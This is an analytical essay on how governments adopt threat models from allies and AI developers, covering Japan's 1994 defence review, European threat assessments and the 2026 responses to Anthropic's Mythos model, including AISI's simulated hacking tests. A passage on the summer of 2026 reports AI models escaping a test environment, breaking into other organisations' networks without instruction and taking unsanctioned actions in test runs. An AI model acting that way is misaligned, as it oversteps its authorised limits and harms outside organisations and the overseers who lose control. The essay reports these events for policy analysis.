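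In June 2025 Pete Hegseth, then the American defence secretary, asked Australia to raise its defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP as soon as possible. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that Australia would decide its own defence policy. His government had accepted much of the American concern about China, but would not let Washington set Australia's defence budget.

### How Washington answered the Higuchi panel

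In 1994 a Japanese panel departed from the view of its ally, the United States. Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa, who led the first government in 38 years without the Liberal Democratic Party, had asked nine people that February to rethink Japanese defence after the Cold War. Hirotaro Higuchi, the head of Asahi Breweries, chaired the panel. Hosokawa had left office by August, so the panel reported to Tomiichi Murayama, a socialist prime minister.

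The panel set out a three-part policy, listing multilateral security cooperation first, the alliance with the United States second, and an efficient Japanese force third. It proposed cutting the authorised strength of the armed forces from about 274,000 to about 240,000. No member suggested leaving the alliance, and the panel devoted a full section to improving it.

American officials and analysts nevertheless worried about the order. Patrick Cronin and Michael Green, two specialists on Japan, warned in a paper that November that Japan might be starting to hedge against an American withdrawal. Their worry was reasonable. Washington had been reducing its forces in Asia and spending most of its energy on trade disputes with Tokyo, so a Japanese panel could well have concluded that Japan needed something besides the alliance.

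The US government tried to remove Japan's reason for hedging. Joseph Nye, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the region, opened talks with Japanese officials while they were still drafting the new defence outline. In February 1995 the Pentagon announced that it would keep about 100,000 troops in East Asia, which ended the planned reductions. Nye could therefore offer Japan a troop commitment as well as arguments.

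The Japanese cabinet adopted the outline in November 1995. It kept the panel's smaller force, cutting the army's ceiling from 180,000 to 160,000, gave more weight to peacekeeping and disaster relief, and retained a place for regional security dialogue. But it described the security arrangements with the United States as "indispensable to Japan's security" and returned them to the centre of the policy. It provided for cooperation with American forces from the start, whereas under the 1976 outline Japan was in principle to repel a small invasion by itself.

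American pressure was one of several causes. North Korea's nuclear programme had brought the region close to war in 1994, and many officials in Japan's foreign and defence ministries had preferred the alliance all along. Nye's talks probably strengthened their position against the panel's. The episode also shows how much an ally can read into the order of a list, since the Americans reacted to the ranking of the alliance, while the proposed cuts in Japanese forces went through largely intact.

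### When the leading ally's priorities moved

By 2025 American officials had stopped asking Europeans to worry about China and wanted them to take over Europe's defence. Hegseth told allied defence officials in February that the United States was giving priority to deterring war with China and could no longer be the main guarantor of European security. In May he added that the "N" in NATO stood for North Atlantic. The American defence strategy of January 2026 described Russia as a "persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members.

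European governments did not lower their own estimates to match. In a June 2025 analysis for the Atlantic Council, Jason Davidson found that Poland, Germany, France and Britain all ranked Russia as their greatest threat, while Italian officials were more concerned about instability around the Mediterranean. He argued that these differences explained much of what each country spent. Poland planned to spend 4.7 percent of national income on defence that year. Italy promised 2 percent, but reportedly expected to reach it largely by counting more items as defence spending, such as the coast guard.

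Britain's Strategic Defence Review began under the Biden administration and ended under Trump's. Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, led it with General Sir Richard Barrons and Fiona Hill, who had advised Trump on Russia in his first term. Hegseth made his February speech while they were working, and two weeks later Prime Minister Keir Starmer brought forward to 2027 the planned rise in defence spending to 2.5 percent of GDP.

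The reviewers reported in June 2025. They called Russia an "immediate and pressing" threat and China a "sophisticated and persistent challenge". They recommended a "NATO First" policy and wrote openly that American priorities were moving to the Indo-Pacific and the American homeland. They did not propose reducing Britain's dependence on the United States in the most sensitive field, nuclear weapons, where Britain uses American Trident missiles. Davidson says this dependence is why Britain drew closer to Washington when France was calling for European independence. The review thus accepted the American demand that Europe do more, but rejected the American ranking of threats, which puts China above Russia.

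Other European reviews followed the same pattern, but with less agreement. Fiott (2026) summarises a study by four Ghent University researchers comparing how 29 European countries viewed Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

| View of Russia | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acute threat to their territory | 7 | Poland, Finland, Estonia |
| Main national security threat | 7 | Germany, France, Britain |
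| Important, but not the dominant threat | 3 | Belgium, Austria, Bulgaria |
| Threat to the European order more than to themselves | 10 | Spain, Italy, Ireland |
| Not a threat | 2 | Slovakia, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán |

Almost every country had become more worried since 2022, but only 14 of the 29 ranked Russia first. Distance from Russia was the best predictor, though domestic politics also mattered. Slovakia's official view changed when Robert Fico returned to power, although the evidence and geography had not changed.

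On 9 July 2026 the EU published a new 20-page threat assessment, after releasing only a four-page memo in 2021. It treated Russia as a lasting military threat and China as a "critical long-term strategic challenge", and no longer used the formula of partner, competitor and rival. Fiott criticises the text for avoiding the hardest case. It does not mention Greenland, which belongs to Denmark and which Trump wanted to acquire, and it calls the United States Europe's "most important strategic partner" while questioning how central that partnership still is. Member states had to approve the text together, and they accepted vague wording to reach agreement, as Canadian and American drafters had in the 1950s.

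On China, NATO and the EU moved in opposite directions. NATO's leaders still called China a systemic challenge in 2024. *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration* (Donmez, 2026) reports that at their summit in Ankara on 7–8 July 2026, they named Russia as a long-term threat and terrorism as a persistent one. An advance text in Secunda TV's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara* also mentions Iran, but not China. The declaration is short, so the leaders may have left China out to save space. But they were also under less American pressure to include it, because Washington now wanted what officials called "NATO 3.0", in which Europeans provide most of their continent's conventional defence. NATO's *Secretary General on the Ankara Summit* (2026) reports that Mark Rutte, the secretary general, presented this as a rebalancing "for the better".

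The EU's tougher language on China, published a day after the summit, is good evidence that European concern did not depend on American pressure. The EU had its own grievances by then, including trade imbalances, Chinese control of critical raw materials and Chinese support for Russia's war. NATO's texts are weaker evidence of European views, since NATO followed Washington's wishes both when it added references to China in 2019 and when it dropped them.

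European governments had also made the opposite mistake of rejecting an ally's correct threat model. The United States tracked the Russian build-up around Ukraine and warned its allies before the invasion of February 2022. Fiott recalls that many in the EU did not take early assessments of the risk seriously because they believed Russia would never attempt a full-scale invasion, and he admits that he and many other analysts had also underplayed the risk.

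## How governments take up threat models from AI developers

European governments were slow to believe Washington in 2022, but in April 2026 the British government accepted a warning from Anthropic, a private American AI developer, and repeated it to business leaders eight days later. Anthropic said its own model could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people.

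### What developers supply

Developers give governments capability test results, risk thresholds and forecasts. A capability test measures how often a model completes a set task. A risk threshold, set in a developer's own safety policy, is the point at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as when a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. A forecast estimates the date by which models will reach some level of ability.

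Material from AI developers covers the capability and the date in a threat model, but very little about who would attack or why. Developers do see some of the attackers who use their services. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. But a developer cannot see groups that use a rival's model or run an open model on their own computers.

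Developers also have a stake in how governments interpret their test results. Alarming results advertise the product and support the company's reputation for caution, but they can also lead to restrictions. Anthropic experienced both effects between April and June 2026.

### Mythos and the British response

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
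| 13 April | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its test results |
| 15 April | British ministers write to business leaders |
| 5 May | The US testing centre announces agreements with three more developers |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign access to two Anthropic models |
| 22 June | The Five Eyes cyber security agencies issue a joint statement |
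| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its order |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a prior test by AISI |
| 12 October | A British minister announces that AISI is testing the latest models |

Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. It did not put the model on general sale. According to S&P Global, it first gave 40 companies access so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them.

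The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

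The researchers also described the test's limits. They had told the model to attack and given it network access. The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not tell whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI could reach this conclusion because it had the model itself, whereas analysts in 2002 had only their allies' reports on Iraq.

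Two days later Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AISI had found Mythos much more capable of cyber attack than any model it had assessed before. They added that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Over a year, that is an eightfold increase rather than slightly less than threefold. The ministers did not explain what was doubling, but AISI's earlier eight-month figure referred to the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need.

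The letter left out AISI's caveat about defenders. British and American governments had also dropped caveats from their public papers on Iraq, but here the omission did less harm. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. These steps mostly help weakly defended organisations, the ones AISI had found to be at risk, and the ministers said the same steps protect against ordinary attacks. The ministers could endorse the threat model within days because acting on it required little from the government and the advice was sound even if the threat turned out to be smaller than expected.

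Anthropic and AISI had measured what a model could do, and the ministers' letter added that criminals would use such models against companies of every size. There was less evidence for this in April than there was the following month. On 11 May, according to TechCentral, Google reported that a prominent criminal group had found a new software flaw with the help of AI and intended to use it in a mass attack, the first time anyone was known to have done so.

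### Whether the alarm was overstated

Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that by 20 May early fears about Mythos were "looking overstated". Many security professionals were calmer than the politicians. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos told reporters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking which bugs were real, deciding which mattered and fixing them.

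Other critics questioned Anthropic's numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker* pointed out that the company had extrapolated its figure of thousands of severe flaws from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in about 90 percent of those reports. That agreement supports the larger figure only if the 198 were typical of the rest. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, noted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody outside the company knew how often Mythos had reported flaws in sound code. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told a reporter that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools, according to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*.

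A third objection was that Mythos was not unusual. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described two studies in which small, freely available models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the researchers in the most widely cited study had told the small models which part of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos had found the flaws without those hints, which is much harder.

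These objections weaken Anthropic's claims about how many flaws Mythos had found and how far ahead of other models it was. They do much less to weaken AISI's results, which did not rely on Anthropic's count. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* concluded that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied, which was a fair reading of the evidence in April.

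In mid-May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) presented this as a rapid advance within a month. On the 32-step simulation, the rise from the earlier version's 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence by itself. If both versions were equally good and finished 9 of the 20 attempts between them, the newer one would finish at least 6 about 18 percent of the time. The second simulation is better evidence, because no earlier model had completed it.

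During the summer, models also broke into real systems. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment in July and compromised another company's network without being told to. Anthropic reported in July that its own models had hacked three organisations. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, none of which caused harm outside the laboratory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. These cases count against the sceptics' doubts that a model like Mythos would soon enable attacks on real targets. They also count against part of the ministers' threat model, because the letter described attackers as criminals using AI, and no person chose the targets in these cases.

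### Washington: from voluntary testing to an export ban

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see the models' full abilities. The May agreements came a month after Mythos, but they extended an existing practice, so they are poor evidence that Mythos changed American policy.

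The executive order of 2 June is better evidence. According to Reuters, the White House was weighing rules for new models by early May, after Mythos had alarmed officials in several countries. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House was ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an earlier draft called on developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The signed order reduced this to 30 days.

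The order's terms appear in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
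3. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.
5. The section does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The order names no company or model, but it selects the models it covers by cyber capability alone. Developers' own thresholds also deal with biological weapons and other dangers, so an order written without Mythos in mind might well have covered more than one type of danger. The order's threshold is secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it is sensible.

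Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the version of Mythos for general users with safeguards against misuse, three days earlier. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The NSA, which was using Mythos, was also affected.

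According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the government's concern behind the order arose from a report by Amazon, whose researchers claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify exploitable flaws. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and also develops its own AI models. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the release and had found no method that defeated them broadly.

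The government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot settle this dispute. The outcome gives Anthropic some support. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic took steps to limit abuse of Fable 5, including a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. If a filter built in under three weeks was enough, the problem was probably not severe. Officials could fairly answer that Anthropic might not have built it so fast without the order.

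Commerce's order was also legally novel. The executive order had ruled out using its own provisions to impose licensing, but Commerce relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the department had consistently treated remote use of software as not an export, and that three of its published opinions still took that view. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

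Five US senators (2026) asked the administration on 3 August to explain its standards and legal authority, and to say which agencies had judged the risk. They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They had to ask who evaluated the models, although the Commerce Department has its own testing centre. In September the administration was still declining to publish its security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

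### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, while the American order was still in force, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning. They expected leading AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The American signatories came from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

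The heads gave no test result, probability or source for this timeline, and did not name a company or model. Like the British ministers, they recommended familiar measures, such as fixing software faster and tightening control over who can use important systems. They described these actions as "not new" but "now urgent".

The five governments that issued the statement had much of their evidence in common. The most capable models came from a few American companies, and a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had tested Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The governments' agreement may therefore have added little confirmation of the danger, like the allies' shared date for the Soviet bomb in 1949. The agencies of 2026 did have their own reports of attacks on their countries, which may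 be why they were confident enough to give a timeline, but they did not publish any of those reports.

### Allies wait for access

British banks heard about the threat from Anthropic's Mythos model before they could use it to look for their own weaknesses. On 22 April, a group convened by the Bank of England declared the financial sector "prepared" for the risks of advanced AI (Bloomberg Law, *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). In late May, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that banks still had no access to the model. He said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis and that the delay seemed "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026).

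In July only a few banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the local arms of American banks, and the large British lenders had no date for getting it. Harriet Rees, appointed by the finance ministry to promote AI in banking, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that Britain needed to build its own models and work with AI companies outside the United States, including Chinese and French ones. The April declaration therefore came from institutions that mostly could not test their systems against the model that had prompted the meeting.

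In September AISI lost access as well. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations but not to AISI before releasing it to approved partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic did not explain why. AISI later wrote that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The EU's cyber security agency received the older Mythos 5 that month, after more than three months of negotiation, but not Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

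On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both firms to withhold them from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The policy may only mean that American testers go first, because Britain's AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month.

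On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He was confident that access would continue, but added, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

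British access depends on voluntary agreements. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory, and in August Narayan had declined to rule out a law. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain but could not easily cover one that its developer offers only to selected American organisations. The exclusion may also harm the United States. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

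RUSI contrasts the American order, which relies on a threshold kept secret from allies, with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. RUSI also warns that allies who cannot count on American models will look for alternatives, a step Rees was already recommending.

### The race argument

Governments could test Mythos, but another threat model from people in the AI industry rests on a forecast that a rival state may be the first to build AI as capable as people and gain a decisive advantage from it.

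The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive field. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority rating, which lets an order go ahead of others at a manufacturer.

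Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. His argument ran as follows:

1. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about tenfold every two years, and better algorithms had added a similar gain.
2. If both trends continued, AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".
3. Such systems could then do AI research themselves and compress a decade of progress into a year or less.
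4. Whichever state led at that point would have an overwhelming military advantage, and China could catch up by stealing secrets from poorly protected American laboratories.
5. The US government would therefore take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts with companies.

The two documents share the Manhattan Project comparison, the goal of AGI, the rivalry with China and the use of contractors. Commissioners could easily have read the essay, which was widely discussed in Washington and Silicon Valley that summer. One of them, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, and had strong links to the technology industry.

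Aschenbrenner may well have influenced some commissioners, but the evidence is circumstantial. The recommendation does not mention him, and the commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, before his essay appeared. Others had already made the Manhattan Project comparison, including the economist Samuel Hammond, who called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in May 2023. The commission also left out the point Aschenbrenner stressed most, the need to protect laboratories from spies. A shared mistake would be better evidence of borrowing than the similarities are.

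The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the recommendation soon after it appeared, because the commission had offered little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. China's published aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 does not show that the state has a programme to reach AGI first, and neither does the stated goal of the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek to build AGI. The commission had a reasonable case that China was a strong competitor in AI, but an American crash programme could persuade Beijing to start one of its own. That would weaken the argument for starting early, which Frisch and Peierls had made in 1940.

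The US executive adopted the language of a race but not the programme. In July 2025 President Trump declared that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to CIO Dive. That November he launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and government data through the Department of Energy. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research. The executive order of June 2026 left companies to build advanced models and asked them to cooperate voluntarily.

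Congress took a smaller step in its defence authorisation act for 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. In their letter of August 2026, the five senators cited competition with China in arguing against sudden restrictions on American models, since foreign customers might switch to Chinese ones. The same threat model can therefore support either a state programme or fewer restrictions on private companies. Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which gave legislators less reason to pay for a programme.

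### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be dangerous and probably futile. It proposed a deterrence argument called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its three authors had ties to the industry. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, at the time.

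Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore treat any bid for it as a threat to their survival. They could detect a bid because it would need very large data centres, and they could sabotage it through spying, cyber attacks or, as a last resort, bombing. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to stop it. The three thought the United States and China were already in this position. They recommended making the arrangement more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on what each side would treat as a provocation.

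Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to deterrence by denial than to mutual destruction, despite its name. Under the nuclear doctrine, a state attacked with nuclear weapons destroys the attacker afterwards, whereas MAIM relies on states acting before a rival succeeds.

A simple inequality shows what it requires. Let D be the loss a state expects if its rival gets superintelligence first, r the probability, in its own judgement, that the rival is about to succeed, s the chance that sabotage would stop the rival, and K the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

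rsD > K

Suppose D is 100 and K is 20. If sabotage always works, a state should act once it thinks the rival has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If sabotage works half the time, the state should wait until it thinks the chance is above 40 percent. If sabotage works one time in five, it is never worthwhile, and a rival who knows this has no reason to fear it.

Most criticism concerns r and s. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that intelligence services which watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which leaves few outward signs, or attack over a breakthrough that never happened. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubted that sabotage would work well enough, since a state can spread its computing over many sites, protect it and repair the damage. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr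 found the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleading because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence is gradual and nobody knows where the threshold is.

Hendrycks later replied that Cold War deterrence had also worked without exact red lines. This is true of NATO's 1967 strategy, but both sides could at least recognise an invasion. Under MAIM, a state must decide whether to attack without being sure what its rival has done. The argument's strongest claim is that rivals would respond, which counts against the commission's programme even if sabotage would often fail.

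Schmidt's connections gave the proposal good access to officials, but there is little public evidence that governments have adopted it. Neither the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 nor the executive order of June 2026 mentions the doctrine. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, a policy the three authors supported, but it has done so since 2022 and cannot have taken the idea from them. A government that planned to sabotage foreign data centres would probably keep the plan secret, so its absence from published strategies is weak evidence that no such plan exists.

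### Anthropic and the British prime minister in November 2026

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were especially worried about AI that carries out AI research, because it could make progress too fast for rivals to follow. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended securities filing, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement was therefore partly a forecast, although Anthropic's safety policy counts an expected acceleration as meeting the threshold.

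On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

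The two statements came 20 days apart and concerned the same kind of danger. British officials had contact with Anthropic through AISI, and a prime minister preparing a speech on AI would probably have heard that a leading company had crossed such a threshold. But Burnham's claim went further than Anthropic's, which was about AI speeding up research at a company run by people. He described AI that would no longer need human direction.

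Burnham also had other reasons to speak. AISI had recorded models taking unsanctioned actions in July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed attacks by their own models, and British testers had spent part of September without access to new American models. Two of the four subjects of his proposed agreement, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, match those events more closely than they match Anthropic's filing. Aschenbrenner had already written in 2024 about AI that improves itself, and the idea is decades older. The public evidence therefore shows similar timing and a shared concern. Drafts of the speech from before 10 November could show whether Anthropic's statement changed what Burnham planned to say.

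## How fast adoption runs, and how AI developers compare with allies

Roosevelt approved research on the atomic bomb within three months of the MAUD Committee's report, while NATO took more than five years to adopt flexible response. British ministers endorsed Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model in eight days. The table shows how long these and two other adoptions took, and the stage each had reached: received, endorsed, planned against or funded.

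| Threat model | Start | End | Interval | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usable atomic bomb | 15 July 1941, MAUD report | 9 October 1941, Roosevelt's go-ahead for research | 86 days | Planned against |
| Small attacks that massive retaliation would not deter | 5 May 1962, McNamara in Athens | 12 December 1967, NATO adopts MC 14/3 | 5 years 7 months | Endorsed; the paper on carrying it out followed in 1969 |
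| China as a rival | December 2017, American strategy | June 2022, NATO's Strategic Concept | 4 years 6 months | Endorsed, in milder words |
| AI that can attack software | 7 April 2026, Mythos announcement | 15 April 2026, British ministers' letter | 8 days | Endorsed |
| AI that can attack software | 7 April 2026, Mythos announcement | 22 June 2026, Five Eyes statement | 76 days | Endorsed by the agencies' heads |

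### Why the raw intervals mislead

A government can endorse a threat model in a letter, but it needs plans and money to act on it. Roosevelt's decision of October 1941 started the planning, and the first money for the new programme followed on 18 December, 156 days after the MAUD report. NATO never planned its forces around China. Some American agencies did act in 2026. In June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut the deadline for dealing with serious flaws in government networks to three days, citing AI threats, according to CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*. A shorter deadline costs far less than a uranium plant, so the two are hard to compare even if both count as planning.

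The measured interval also depends on the starting date. For MAUD, it is 86 days from the committee's report but 19 months from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The same is true of Mythos in 2026, because officials knew about it before the public did. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology chief executives about model security in the run-up to the release. Bessent then convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, which few governments could do without some notice.

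The evidence behind the warning was older still. Sandra Joyce, a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee that Google had expected for years that AI would find software flaws (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He told the same hearing that in the summer of 2024 an AI agent in a US defence research contest found and fixed a flaw in a widely used database. In 2025, he said, Berkeley researchers using ordinary commercial models found 15 previously unknown flaws, and a Google agent found about 20. The British letter came about 20 months after the 2024 contest, roughly as long as the atomic bomb proposal from Birmingham took to win Roosevelt's approval.

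Survivorship bias also distorts estimates of adoption speed. Historians mostly study warnings that governments acted on, because those left large archives, and nobody keeps a list of the allied papers that a committee filed and forgot. Recent cases add a further bias, because only quick adoptions have had time to finish. Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance each month of adopting a given threat model. The average wait is then 20 months, but among the threat models it adopts in the first year, the average is only about six months. An observer who looks back after a year cannot see how long the others will take. Anyone who counts AI warnings in December 2026 will therefore find governments faster than they are.

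### What speeds adoption and what slows it

Adoption tends to be faster during war and after visible shocks. Britain was at war when its scientists reported on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 each hardened allied views of Moscow.

Officials' shock may owe more to what they notice than to what has changed. Meserole argued that Mythos was on trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026 and Mythos scored 93 percent, which he called only slightly above the projection. But Mythos left only 7 percent of the tasks unsolved, about half the 13 percent forecast. The British government's own testers also told ministers that progress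 in cyber attack had sped up, which fits poorly with a steady trend. Meserole's point holds better for the timing of governments' response, because much of the evidence that AI could find real flaws had already been public for a year or more.

A receiving body has one less reason to wait when it can repeat the test behind a claim. AISI tried Mythos on its own exercises and published the results six days after the announcement. In the 1960s nobody could test whether Moscow still believed in massive retaliation, so the allies could go on arguing about it. A repeatable test is not essential, though. Roosevelt made his decision four weeks before Compton's committee finished checking the British figures.

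The number of people who must agree matters a great deal. If each of n governments independently has a probability q of being ready by a given date, the chance that all of them are ready is

qⁿ

If each minister independently has a 90 percent chance (q) of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 81 percent for two ministers, 23 percent for the 14 allies that adopted flexible response, and 4 percent for the 30 members NATO had in 2022. Real governments influence one another and bargain, so their chances are better than these figures. They bargain partly over wording, which helps explain why NATO's text on China was milder than the American one.

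Low cost can also speed adoption, as with the British letter. But NATO took four and a half years to write a few sentences about China, even though they committed no member to buy anything, partly because some members had a lot of trade to lose.

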